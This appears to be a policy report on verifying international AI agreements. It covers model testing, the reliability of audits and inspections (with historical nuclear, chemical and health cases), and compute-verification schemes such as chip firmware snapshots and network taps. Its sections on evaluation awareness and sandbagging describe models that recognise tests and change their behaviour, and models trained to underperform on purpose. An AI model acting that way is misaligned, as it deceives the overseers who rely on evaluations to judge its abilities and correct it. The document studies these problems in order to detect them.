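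All of this relies on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The arrangement is also one-sided, because American companies do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so Chinese testers cannot download them.

### Testing a model that only its developer has

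Models are harder to test before their developers release the weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before that deadline. Because of the way the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only a selection of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results were useful to have within a week of the launch, but they are much less precise than those for GLM-5.2.

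A developer decides whether outside groups can test its unreleased model, and on what terms. Companies sometimes agree to these tests. For example, AISI, METR and another outside group tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Even developers that cooperate with outside evaluators set conditions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full text of a model's reasoning. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare with others. It also warned that models from one family might share blind spots, so an OpenAI model might miss what another OpenAI model had done wrong.

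### Is the tested model the one in use?

A cryptographic fingerprint identifies the weights file that the testers examined, but it does not prove that a data centre is running that file. The chain of custody therefore has to extend from the laboratory to the servers that run the model for users.

At AAL-2, auditors would look for a statistical signature by putting the same questions to the tested model and the public service and comparing the answers. A substitute model that gave the same answer as the original 95% of the time would have a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of matching it on all of 100 independent questions. Real comparisons are harder to interpret because a model's answers vary at random and developers make legitimate changes. Many developers, for example, run a compressed version of their weights to save money, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in compressed form to match what Z.ai appeared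 to be offering its users. Auditors therefore need to know how much variation is normal before they treat a mismatch as a violation.

The comparison also requires access to the deployed model. Anyone can query a public service, and testers can do so anonymously. But if a model runs only inside a ministry or an army, outsiders would have to take the government's word for which weights it had installed.

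### Does the model show everything it can do?

If a model solves a hard task while following the rules, it clearly has the ability to solve it. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to. A test that counted only correct answers would have missed this. Failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be too hard for the model, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

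Recent models complicate this because they often suspect they are being tested. AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An OpenAI study described by Exame found such suspicions in the written reasoning of six models. Depending on the model, they appeared in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of coding sessions from real use. So the models are sometimes wrong, but they distinguish tests from real use well enough that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

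Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap, because a model that acts more cautiously in a test calls for the opposite correction to one that acts more recklessly.

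None of these figures measures how often a model deliberately scores below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Between rival states, a more worrying possibility is that a developer has trained a model to do this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI researchers and colleagues tested whether sandbagging can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on correct answers was the most consistent way to bring out hidden ability, but it could also improve a model that was not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

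That false alarm may be tolerable for verification, though. If an agreement limits what a model can do, inspectors mainly need to know how capable it becomes after thorough training to draw out its abilities, not why it scored lower before. This training requires the model's weights. Testers have the weights for GLM-5.2, but they would need the developer's permission to train a secret model.

### Are there other models?

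Even a perfect test of one model does not show what a developer's other models can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes a mild case in which the version METR examined before the November release was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic sold, and Anthropic also had another internal model. Both facts are public because Anthropic and METR disclosed them, and an outsider who tested only the product would not have learned either.

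According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders told the British prime minister in a letter published on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn late what AI can do, even in friendly countries.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still worry that China has a secret advantage. Qian considers many of these fears ill-informed, but another test of a published Chinese model is unlikely to calm someone who is worried about an unpublished one. Ruling out a secret model requires evidence of how China's computing power was used, for example from re-running declared training.

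### Labour audits in Xinjiang

Auditors can ask a developer's staff whether other models exist, but the answers are unreliable if the staff fear punishment by the government. Labour auditors faced this problem in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that grew about a fifth of the world's cotton. Clothing brands hire these auditors to visit suppliers, compare payrolls with time sheets and interview workers in private. By 2020, researchers and the US government were alleging that the Chinese state forced Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities to work in the region's fields and factories.

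In September 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that five audit organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France and TÜV SÜD of Germany, would no longer carry out labour audits in Xinjiang. According to a US government advisory issued that July, auditors there had reportedly been detained, threatened and stopped at the airport. The advisory added that auditors might have to work through a government interpreter, and that pervasive surveillance made workers afraid to speak truthfully.

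A worker who tells an auditor "I chose this job" may mean it, or may fear detention for saying anything else. If free and coerced workers both give that answer, more interviews won't help the auditor tell them apart. In 2023, Volkswagen commissioned an audit of its joint-venture plant in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and the auditors reported no sign of forced labour. Markus Löning, whose consultancy led the work, conceded that employees who knew of a problem could not have said so in an interview, and that the finding was based mainly on documents.

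When the audit firms left Xinjiang, they stopped issuing worthless certificates, but their departure didn't reveal which factories used forced labour. The US Congress responded with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which President Biden signed in December 2021 and which took effect in June 2022. Customs officers previously needed evidence against a shipment to stop it. Under the act, they presume that forced labour went into any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, unless the importer provides "clear and convincing evidence" that it didn't. Hardly anybody can prove that workers in Xinjiang are free, so importers have mostly tried to show that their goods contain nothing from there.

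China denies that there is forced labour in Xinjiang. It says its employment programmes are voluntary and reduce poverty, that hostile forces abroad invented the allegations, and that the American law interferes in its internal affairs and breaks international trade rules. It also says that foreigners are welcome to visit the region but that it opposes investigations which presume guilt. The UN human rights office questioned in its August 2022 report how voluntary the labour programmes could be, given their close links to the state's campaign against extremism.

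### Reversing the burden of proof for AI

An AI agreement could contain a similar presumption, under which a developer that refuses an agreed audit is presumed to have broken the rule. This would remove the reward for stalling, because missing logs would count against whoever should have kept them, rather than helping the accused as they do under the usual burden of proof.

Such a presumption places the burden of uncertainty on the state that refuses an audit, but refusal can be weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that 20% of states are cheating, that 90% of those would refuse an audit, and that half of the honest states would also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability that a state is cheating only from 20% to 31%. Treating every refusal as a violation would punish more honest states than dishonest ones, so the penalty should probably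 be modest, such as a pause in technology sales that ends once the state admits the auditors.

The American law also works because the United States controls access to a market that exporters want, and because its officers can stop a container at a port. AI models are harder to stop because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and pass it on under another name. Chips, like cotton, are physical goods, so a country that exports them could require buyers to account for the chips they already have before they receive more. This would give the exporting country little leverage over a state that makes enough chips of its own, and a ban on selling AI services abroad would not affect an army that built a model for its own use.

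Proving compliance is the larger difficulty. An importer can rebut the presumption by tracing a shirt's cotton to Texas, but a developer cannot prove that it has trained no secret model by documenting the one it sells. It would have to account for all its computing power, and Brundage and colleagues did not expect auditors to be able to confirm such an account until 2027 at the earliest. If the presumption covered secret training runs today, even honest developers could not rebut it.

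A narrower version is more practical. It could require developers to prove only what they already can, such as that the model they offer to the public is the one that passed the tests. The United States imposed its import law unilaterally, but an agreement would require both governments to accept the rule for themselves. American companies would then face the same presumption whenever they turned Chinese auditors away.

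## On-site inspections and the host state's power over them

A treaty can give inspectors something that companies seldom give auditors, a legal right to enter. But the host state, on whose territory they work, still issues their visas, guards the gate and supplies the escorts. It has some power over every step of an inspection:

| Step | What the host state controls | What can limit its power |
|---|---|---|
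| Choice of site | Which sites it declares | Satellite images, foreign intelligence, a right to visit undeclared sites |
| Notice | Visas, and who hears of the visit in advance | Short notice, inspectors who live in the country |
| Entry | The gate, and claims of danger or military secrecy | A deadline for access, a watch on the exits |
| Measurement | Which rooms and machines inspectors may examine, and whether samples leave | The inspectors' own instruments, laboratories abroad |
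| Interviews | Which witnesses appear, who listens, what happens to them later | Private interviews, protection abroad |
| Report | What the inspectors may publish about its sites | Publication rules agreed in advance |

Advance notice weakens an inspection most when it gives the host enough time to remove the evidence. Uranium leaves traces that are very hard to clean up, and moving heavy machinery takes cranes and lorries, but a host can move a hospital patient with only an ambulance.

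### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the reactors, laboratory and store they checked took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites.

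The inspectors followed the rules of the time, which covered only nuclear material a state had declared, and Iraq used uranium it had never declared. In training material from PNNL, a US national laboratory, a safeguards specialist attributes this narrow approach to what governments then thought was needed, not just to the IAEA. Governments also had reasons to keep inspections narrow. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, finds that negotiators were under pressure to protect state and commercial secrets, limit costs and disruption, and keep their own industries competitive.

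After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and admit inspectors to any suspected site. The first team arrived in May 1991. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, but somebody had also stripped the buildings, burned records and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the work done there. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the inspectors noticed that the power supply was far larger than such a factory would need.

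Reconnaissance photographs from foreign intelligence then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnets for enriching uranium, just after the first team left. A second team traced the discs to a military camp in June, but guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the discs were gone. Three days later the team arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

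On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. In September another inspection team found the weapons programme's papers in two Baghdad buildings, including a progress report on the design of a bomb. When the team refused to give up the papers, Iraqi officials held it in a car park for several days.

These inspectors had powers that no government would grant voluntarily. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, yet a three-day delay defeated one visit. The inspectors also needed to know where to go. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is critical to effective verification, although it creates risks for both the agencies that provide it and the inspectorates that receive it. Kelley (2023), in a study of inspections in Iraq and Libya for SIPRI, a Swedish arms control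 research institute, concludes that inspectors who give away rights find it hard to recover them.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. A state that accepts it must report much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and ask to see others to settle a question. An article in the IAEA's bulletin argues that with such authority in 1991, inspectors would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems likely, because inspectors already visited Tuwaitha. Tarmiya was a separate site, and the protocol would have helped there only if somebody had already suspected it.

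The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors also made it easier to distrust later inspections that found nothing, and probably contributed to the mistaken judgement in 2002–03 that Iraq still had banned weapons.

### Hospitals in Beijing, April 2003

SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) sent experts to China the following March, but China did not let them into Guangdong until eight days after they arrived. They also had to wait until 9 April for permission to inspect Beijing's military hospitals, according to Huang's chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

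WHO inspectors visited two military hospitals in Beijing on 15 April 2003, during the SARS outbreak. *Beijing Hoodwinks WHO Inspectors* (TIME, 2003) cites doctors who said that one of them, No. 309, moved 46 SARS patients to a hotel on its grounds that day and left about ten in the ward. At a civilian hospital, staff reportedly put 31 infected colleagues into ambulances and drove them around the city until the WHO team had gone. The team had announced that visit at the last minute, so a few hours' notice was apparently enough time to hide patients. Most of TIME's sources were anonymous, and No. 309 and the civilian hospital would not comment, but doctors at both confirmed the accounts.

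The WHO team still concluded, correctly, that military hospitals had SARS cases they had not officially reported. On 16 April, according to PBS (2003), one of its members said there was "no doubt" about this. The inspectors had seen patients in those hospitals and received data on new cases. They were also following up public allegations by Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, which they called "very credible". But the Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS* reports that the inspectors could not publish details of what they had seen in the military hospitals without the defence ministry's permission.

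It is unclear who ordered the transfers. Huang writes that parts of the government were also hiding information from one another. Beijing's city authorities concealed the scale of the outbreak from the national leadership, and the army, which ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals, withheld its figures from the health ministry until mid-April. A ministry that invites inspectors in good faith may therefore be unable to promise that they will see everything. The ministry that signed an AI agreement could have the same problem if the army ran its own AI data centres.

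### The challenge inspections nobody has requested

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, requested by another party to the agreement. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to request one since 1997. The host cannot refuse the inspection. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members.

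No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in almost thirty years, despite plenty of suspicions. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for an inspection. A week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed suspected chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have used their treaty right to request an inspection instead.

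Governments rarely explain why they did not ask for an inspection, so outsiders partly have to guess at their reasons. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should first try to resolve doubts among themselves whenever possible. This does not limit their right to an inspection, but a request still looks like an announcement that diplomacy has failed. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to say where inspectors should look, and can expect the accused to demand an inspection in return.

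An accuser also has to consider what happens if the inspectors find nothing. The convention's detailed rules give the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site, although they can watch the exits in the meantime. Suppose a government is 80% sure of a violation, but an inspection with this much warning would detect it only 30% of the time. A clean result should then reduce its suspicion only to 74%. The accused state would still present the result as an acquittal, and many other governments would probably accept it as one.

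Even a successful inspection might not settle whether a state has broken the convention, which, according to Trapp, is vague about who decides. The Executive Council has to review the inspectors' report, but it needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, to act on it, and disputes over Syria have left the council badly divided. In Syria the OPCW instead created special missions to establish the facts, which gave governments a less confrontational option.

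The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to establish a precedent for challenge inspections. One way to do this without a quarrel would be to make the first request to a friendly country. An AI agreement could instead give each side a fixed number of inspections a year, as New START did with its 18, so that neither side would have to accuse the other in order to inspect.

### What the IAEA still knows about Iran

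Until June 2025, the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost every day. Then Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November, but Iran ended the inspection arrangement that month. New American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Since then, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

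The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, dated 4 June 2026, shows that inspectors know less about Iran's enriched uranium than they did when the bombing began on 13 June 2025. That day Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have since seen satellite images of vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where some of the uranium was stored, but they cannot say how much is still there.

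The IAEA has had a gap in its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month. The IAEA does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is, because it had to cancel its visit when the attacks began.

Inspectors have lost what they call "continuity of knowledge". Once they have measured a container, they can seal it and keep a camera on it, and the measurement stays valid as long as nobody disturbs the seal or the camera. Without them, the measurement shows only what was there when it was taken. For illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody moves a container. After 17 months, from June 2025 to November 2026, the chance that it is still in place is 0.95^17, or about 42%.

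Letting the inspectors back in would not recover all the lost information. If they found 300 kg of the most highly enriched uranium, they would still have to work out whether the bombing had destroyed the other 141 kg or somebody had taken it.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. The agency lacked evidence, which does not mean that Iran has diverted any. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says the agency proposed a gradual return to inspections. Its governing board had already voted in September, by 23 to three with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Security Council is unlikely to do much, because Russia and China both voted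 against reporting Iran and can veto the council's decisions.

Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. Iran clearly does fear attack, since both rounds of bombing followed critical IAEA findings. But it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites before the first attack, and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol four years before that attack. Still, a government with nothing to hide might hesitate to give inspectors a list that an enemy could use to choose targets.

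### Why honest states resist inspection

Iran's case is extreme, but Daley (2026) reports in *Proving the Negative* that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see the same difficulty in arms control generally. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security explains why arms control is so rare.

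A simplified version uses the condition for deterrence from the inspection games. Let a be the amount of access. More access raises the detection probability p(a), but also the harm L(a) to the security of an honest state. If B is what the agreement is worth to that state, a workable agreement needs some level of access at which

p(a) > g / (g + c) and L(a) < B,

where g and c are again the gain from an undetected violation and the cost of being caught. If the least access that would deter cheating already costs an honest state more than the agreement is worth, even two governments that both want to comply will not sign.

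Some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley also describes, ask how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a factory that owns one may have trade secrets unrelated to weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, although governments also disagreed about biodefence and export controls. Large AI data centres fall somewhere in between, because they are easy to see but a business, a university or an army can use the same chips.

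In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over on-site inspections while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections would be necessary. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

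Neither figure, three inspections a year or seven, came from a technical calculation. Suppose that instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year and that one was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of reaching the test site, and seven would have a 14% chance. If other intelligence narrowed the list to ten tremors, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Both sides therefore need to know how many suspicious events other methods leave unexplained before they can judge how much a given number of inspections would achieve. Choosing between 30% and 70% is still a political decision about how much risk to accept and how much spying to tolerate.

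### Can inspectors learn enough without learning too much?

Daley argues that replacing inspectors with sensors can increase the risk of exposing sensitive information, because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also draw other conclusions from the same data. Regular reports on how a country uses its chips could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. A rival could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better software.

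Fear of this leads the inspected state to share less. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid. Opponents of an agreement can use the remaining doubts to demand a standard that nobody could meet. In the test-ban talks, they argued that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was.

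One option is managed access, in which the host covers equipment unrelated to the agreement or allows measurements that reveal only the answer to an agreed question. American inspectors used a version of this at the gates of a Soviet missile factory. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how they spent two decades X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. They had to look inside because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out. The inspectors could check for banned missiles without touring the production line, and the arrangement was mutual, with Soviet inspectors watching a factory in Utah.

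Both sides also have to trust the measuring equipment. The inspectors worry that the host has altered it to hide a violation, and the host worries that it contains a hidden surveillance device. One solution is for one side to build ten identical devices and let the other pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A builder who had altered one device would have a 10% chance of it being used, and a 90% chance of being caught if the examiners could recognise the alteration. This works better for simple instruments than for computer chips, which are too complicated to check fully by taking them apart. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of talks.

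Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools can make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Daley wants any such tool to have "filterability", meaning that the tool separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what was collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of information unrelated to compliance in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole system could do the same against a hostile government.

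The missile factory example suggests that Daley's cycle is avoidable when a measurement can answer the inspectors' question yes or no. Daley recommends that the two sides test candidate systems together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the later nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, which is far too long for AI.

### What inspectors could find at AI sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses inspections at AI chip factories, AI developers' offices and data centres.

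A chip factory is the easiest of these to inspect. Making advanced chips takes lithography machines, which print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could count these machines, or measure the floor area, to estimate the most that a factory could produce. But the real output could be far below that limit. Suppose a machine processes 150 wafers an hour, each wafer passes through it 15 times, and a finished wafer yields 60 large chips. One machine could then support up to 432,000 chips a month. If the factory reported 150,000, inspectors could not tell from the machine count whether it had used the rest of the time to make phone processors or more of the large chips. Inspectors who stayed at the factory could count the chips leaving it, as the Americans counted missiles.

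Inspectors at a developer's office could read code, examine test results and ask engineers whether the company follows its own safety rules. These visits can uncover careless work or a missing test, but they expose the company's most valuable secrets, such as new training methods. A government could also hide a project by giving it to an organisation it had never registered as an AI developer.

Inspectors at a data centre can check physical claims. They can read serial numbers, confirm the types of chip and see how the machines are connected, then use this to calculate the site's computing capacity. Checking the roughly 300 chips needed to detect a 1% error rate would be practical. If it took 20 minutes to open a server and examine a chip, four pairs of inspectors would need about three working days. The operator would have to interrupt some customers' work but not reveal what they were computing.

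Hiding 100,000 chips at a day's notice would be close to impossible, but an operator can stop a computation in seconds, so even a surprise inspection may come too late to catch a forbidden training run in progress. A training run also leaves much weaker traces than nuclear work does. IAEA inspectors spent years investigating uranium particles found at undeclared sites in Iran, but a finished computation leaves no such residue. An AI chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the chip itself doesn't show what it was used for.

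An inspector who arrives on day 30 could confirm that all 100,000 declared chips are present without learning what they were computing on day 29. Inspectors would therefore need records from the time of the computation. Wasil and colleagues note that detecting forbidden runs from such records would probably require chips that log their own activity, and that many chips already in use lack this feature. Even where logs exist, the operator may have altered them or the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Inspectors also could not see a changed circuit among an H100's 80 billion transistors from the outside, and taking the chip apart to look would destroy it.

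## Checking what declared data centres compute

To learn what a data centre's chips computed, inspectors have to compare the state's declaration with records made during the computation. Those records can come from the chips, the cables that connect them or their power supply. No single source is yet both precise and hard for a state to tamper with, so most proposals combine several.

### Shavit's scheme of 2023

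Many later proposals build on the design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla is a language model). During a large training run, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In this design, the firmware would pause each chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy those weights. The owner would keep the copy, and the firmware would record a cryptographic fingerprint of it that the owner could not change.

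The developer would also keep a "training transcript" of the data, settings and intermediate weights for every run. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the state's list, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run behind them. Re-running parts of the training would show whether the transcript was genuine. Shavit thought it would be very hard to invent a second believable training history that ended in the same weights. A genuine transcript would also show how large the run was and what data went into it.

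The number of chips to inspect follows from the sampling arithmetic used for lists of chips. Suppose a state owns C chips that can each perform a FLOP per day, and a forbidden run of H FLOP lasts T days. If chips save f snapshots a day on average and inspectors visit every m days, the chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run is

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fm)).

The fraction H/(aTC) is the share of the state's chips that the run needs, and the bracketed term is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot since the last visit. Catching the run with probability p takes about ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) chip inspections in total over the run.

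In a state with 100,000 H100s, a year-long training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy only about 314 of them at full speed. With monthly visits, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching it. A run the size of GPT-3, the 2020 language model, is about 30 times smaller and would require 24,300 inspections a year for the same chance. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could check ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 FLOP.

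This estimate is encouraging, but it covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from earlier in the run could have come from a legal run. It also assumes that the firmware works as intended. Shavit acknowledged that owners with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's protections, and the scheme relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems for engineers to solve, and several are still unsolved.

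### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four questions: (1) whether the declared work produced the models and outputs that the state says it did, (2) whether those models have the required properties, (3) whether the known data centres did anything else, and (4) whether any data centres or large collections of chips went undeclared. The mechanisms in this section address the first and third questions. Tests of models address the second, and searches for hidden sites address the fourth.

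The paper proposes six "layers", each of which should eventually be enough to answer all four questions on its own. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors combined with re-running some of the declared work.

| Mechanism | Input | Output | Maturity in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
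| Chip security features | The chip's own record of code, models and data | Signed certificates of what it ran | On sale, for ordinary cybersecurity | Inspectors must trust the chip and its maker |
| Network taps | Copies of data traffic | Fingerprints that the operator must later be able to explain | Ordinary taps are common; the version for treaties is a design | Data must have no other way out of the building |
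| Power and other sensors | Electrical measurements | An estimate of the kind or amount of work | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites | Different work can use the same energy |
| Re-running | Code, data and weights for a random piece of declared work | A match or a mismatch | Small demonstrations | Both sides must trust the computers that do it |

The layers, which Baker and colleagues call "largely independent", rely on different technology, so a flaw in a chip's firmware would not affect a power meter outside it. But all three hardware layers depend on the physical security of a building on the host state's territory. If the host can replace equipment while nobody is watching, it may be able to compromise several layers together, so a set of clean results is weaker evidence than it would be if the layers were fully independent.

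### Security features inside the chip

Two existing features could help a chip certify what it computes. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless an approved party has signed its system software. Confidential computing lets several parties supply encrypted data to an agreed program, which returns a signed result without revealing the data. With both, a chip could issue a certificate for every job that states which code and data produced which model. Inspectors would then check the certificates against the declaration without seeing the model.

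Of the four mechanisms, confidential computing gives the most direct evidence, because inspectors don't have to infer the computation from outside measurements. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, running safety tests on a model while keeping both the model and the test questions private.

Those products protect customers from ordinary hackers, but a treaty would have to protect the evidence from a government that owns the chip and may control its manufacturer. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers can't repair many hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

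Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working without regular proof of compliance. That would turn a check into enforcement, and few governments would want a rival to be able to shut down their chips. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. Deutsche Börse, for example, installed 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Using taps for AI verification is difficult because the traffic contains customers' messages and trade secrets, which no operator will hand to a foreign inspectorate.

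*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every link between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The device would compute fingerprints of the traffic and send only those to the inspectorate, while the operator would store the traffic. The inspectorate could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking.

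Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts this idea at the centre of a complete system. One request to a chatbot would pass through it as follows:

1. The request enters the data centre, and the answer leaves over the same tapped link.
2. The tap computes fingerprints of the passing data without interpreting them, and both governments store the fingerprints.
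3. The operator keeps the data and writes a list of which fingerprints belong to which piece of work.
4. Weeks or years later, the inspectorate challenges a random set of fingerprints. If the operator can't produce the data, or the data don't match, it has failed the check.
5. Computers in a sealed room repeat the declared computation and compare the answers.
6. Software examines the work for forbidden uses and releases a short verdict to both sides.

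The design tries to avoid any electronic device that both governments would have to trust. The inspectorate supplies the tap, and a passive splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits. The operator can then compute the same fingerprints and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. In its simplest form, the splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect much more easily than a processor.

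The inspectorate would hold only fingerprints, which partly answers Daley's concern that a rival might keep sensitive records and analyse them years later. The operator must still keep the original data for years, and the inspectorate can analyse it with better software as that becomes available.

A tap on the outside links makes it hard to take out the results of undeclared work unnoticed, though it does not stop the work inside the building. The perimeter does not have to block every leak. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden leaks below kilobits per second, and at one kilobit per second a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to copy. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the inspectorate's computers there handle the operator's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

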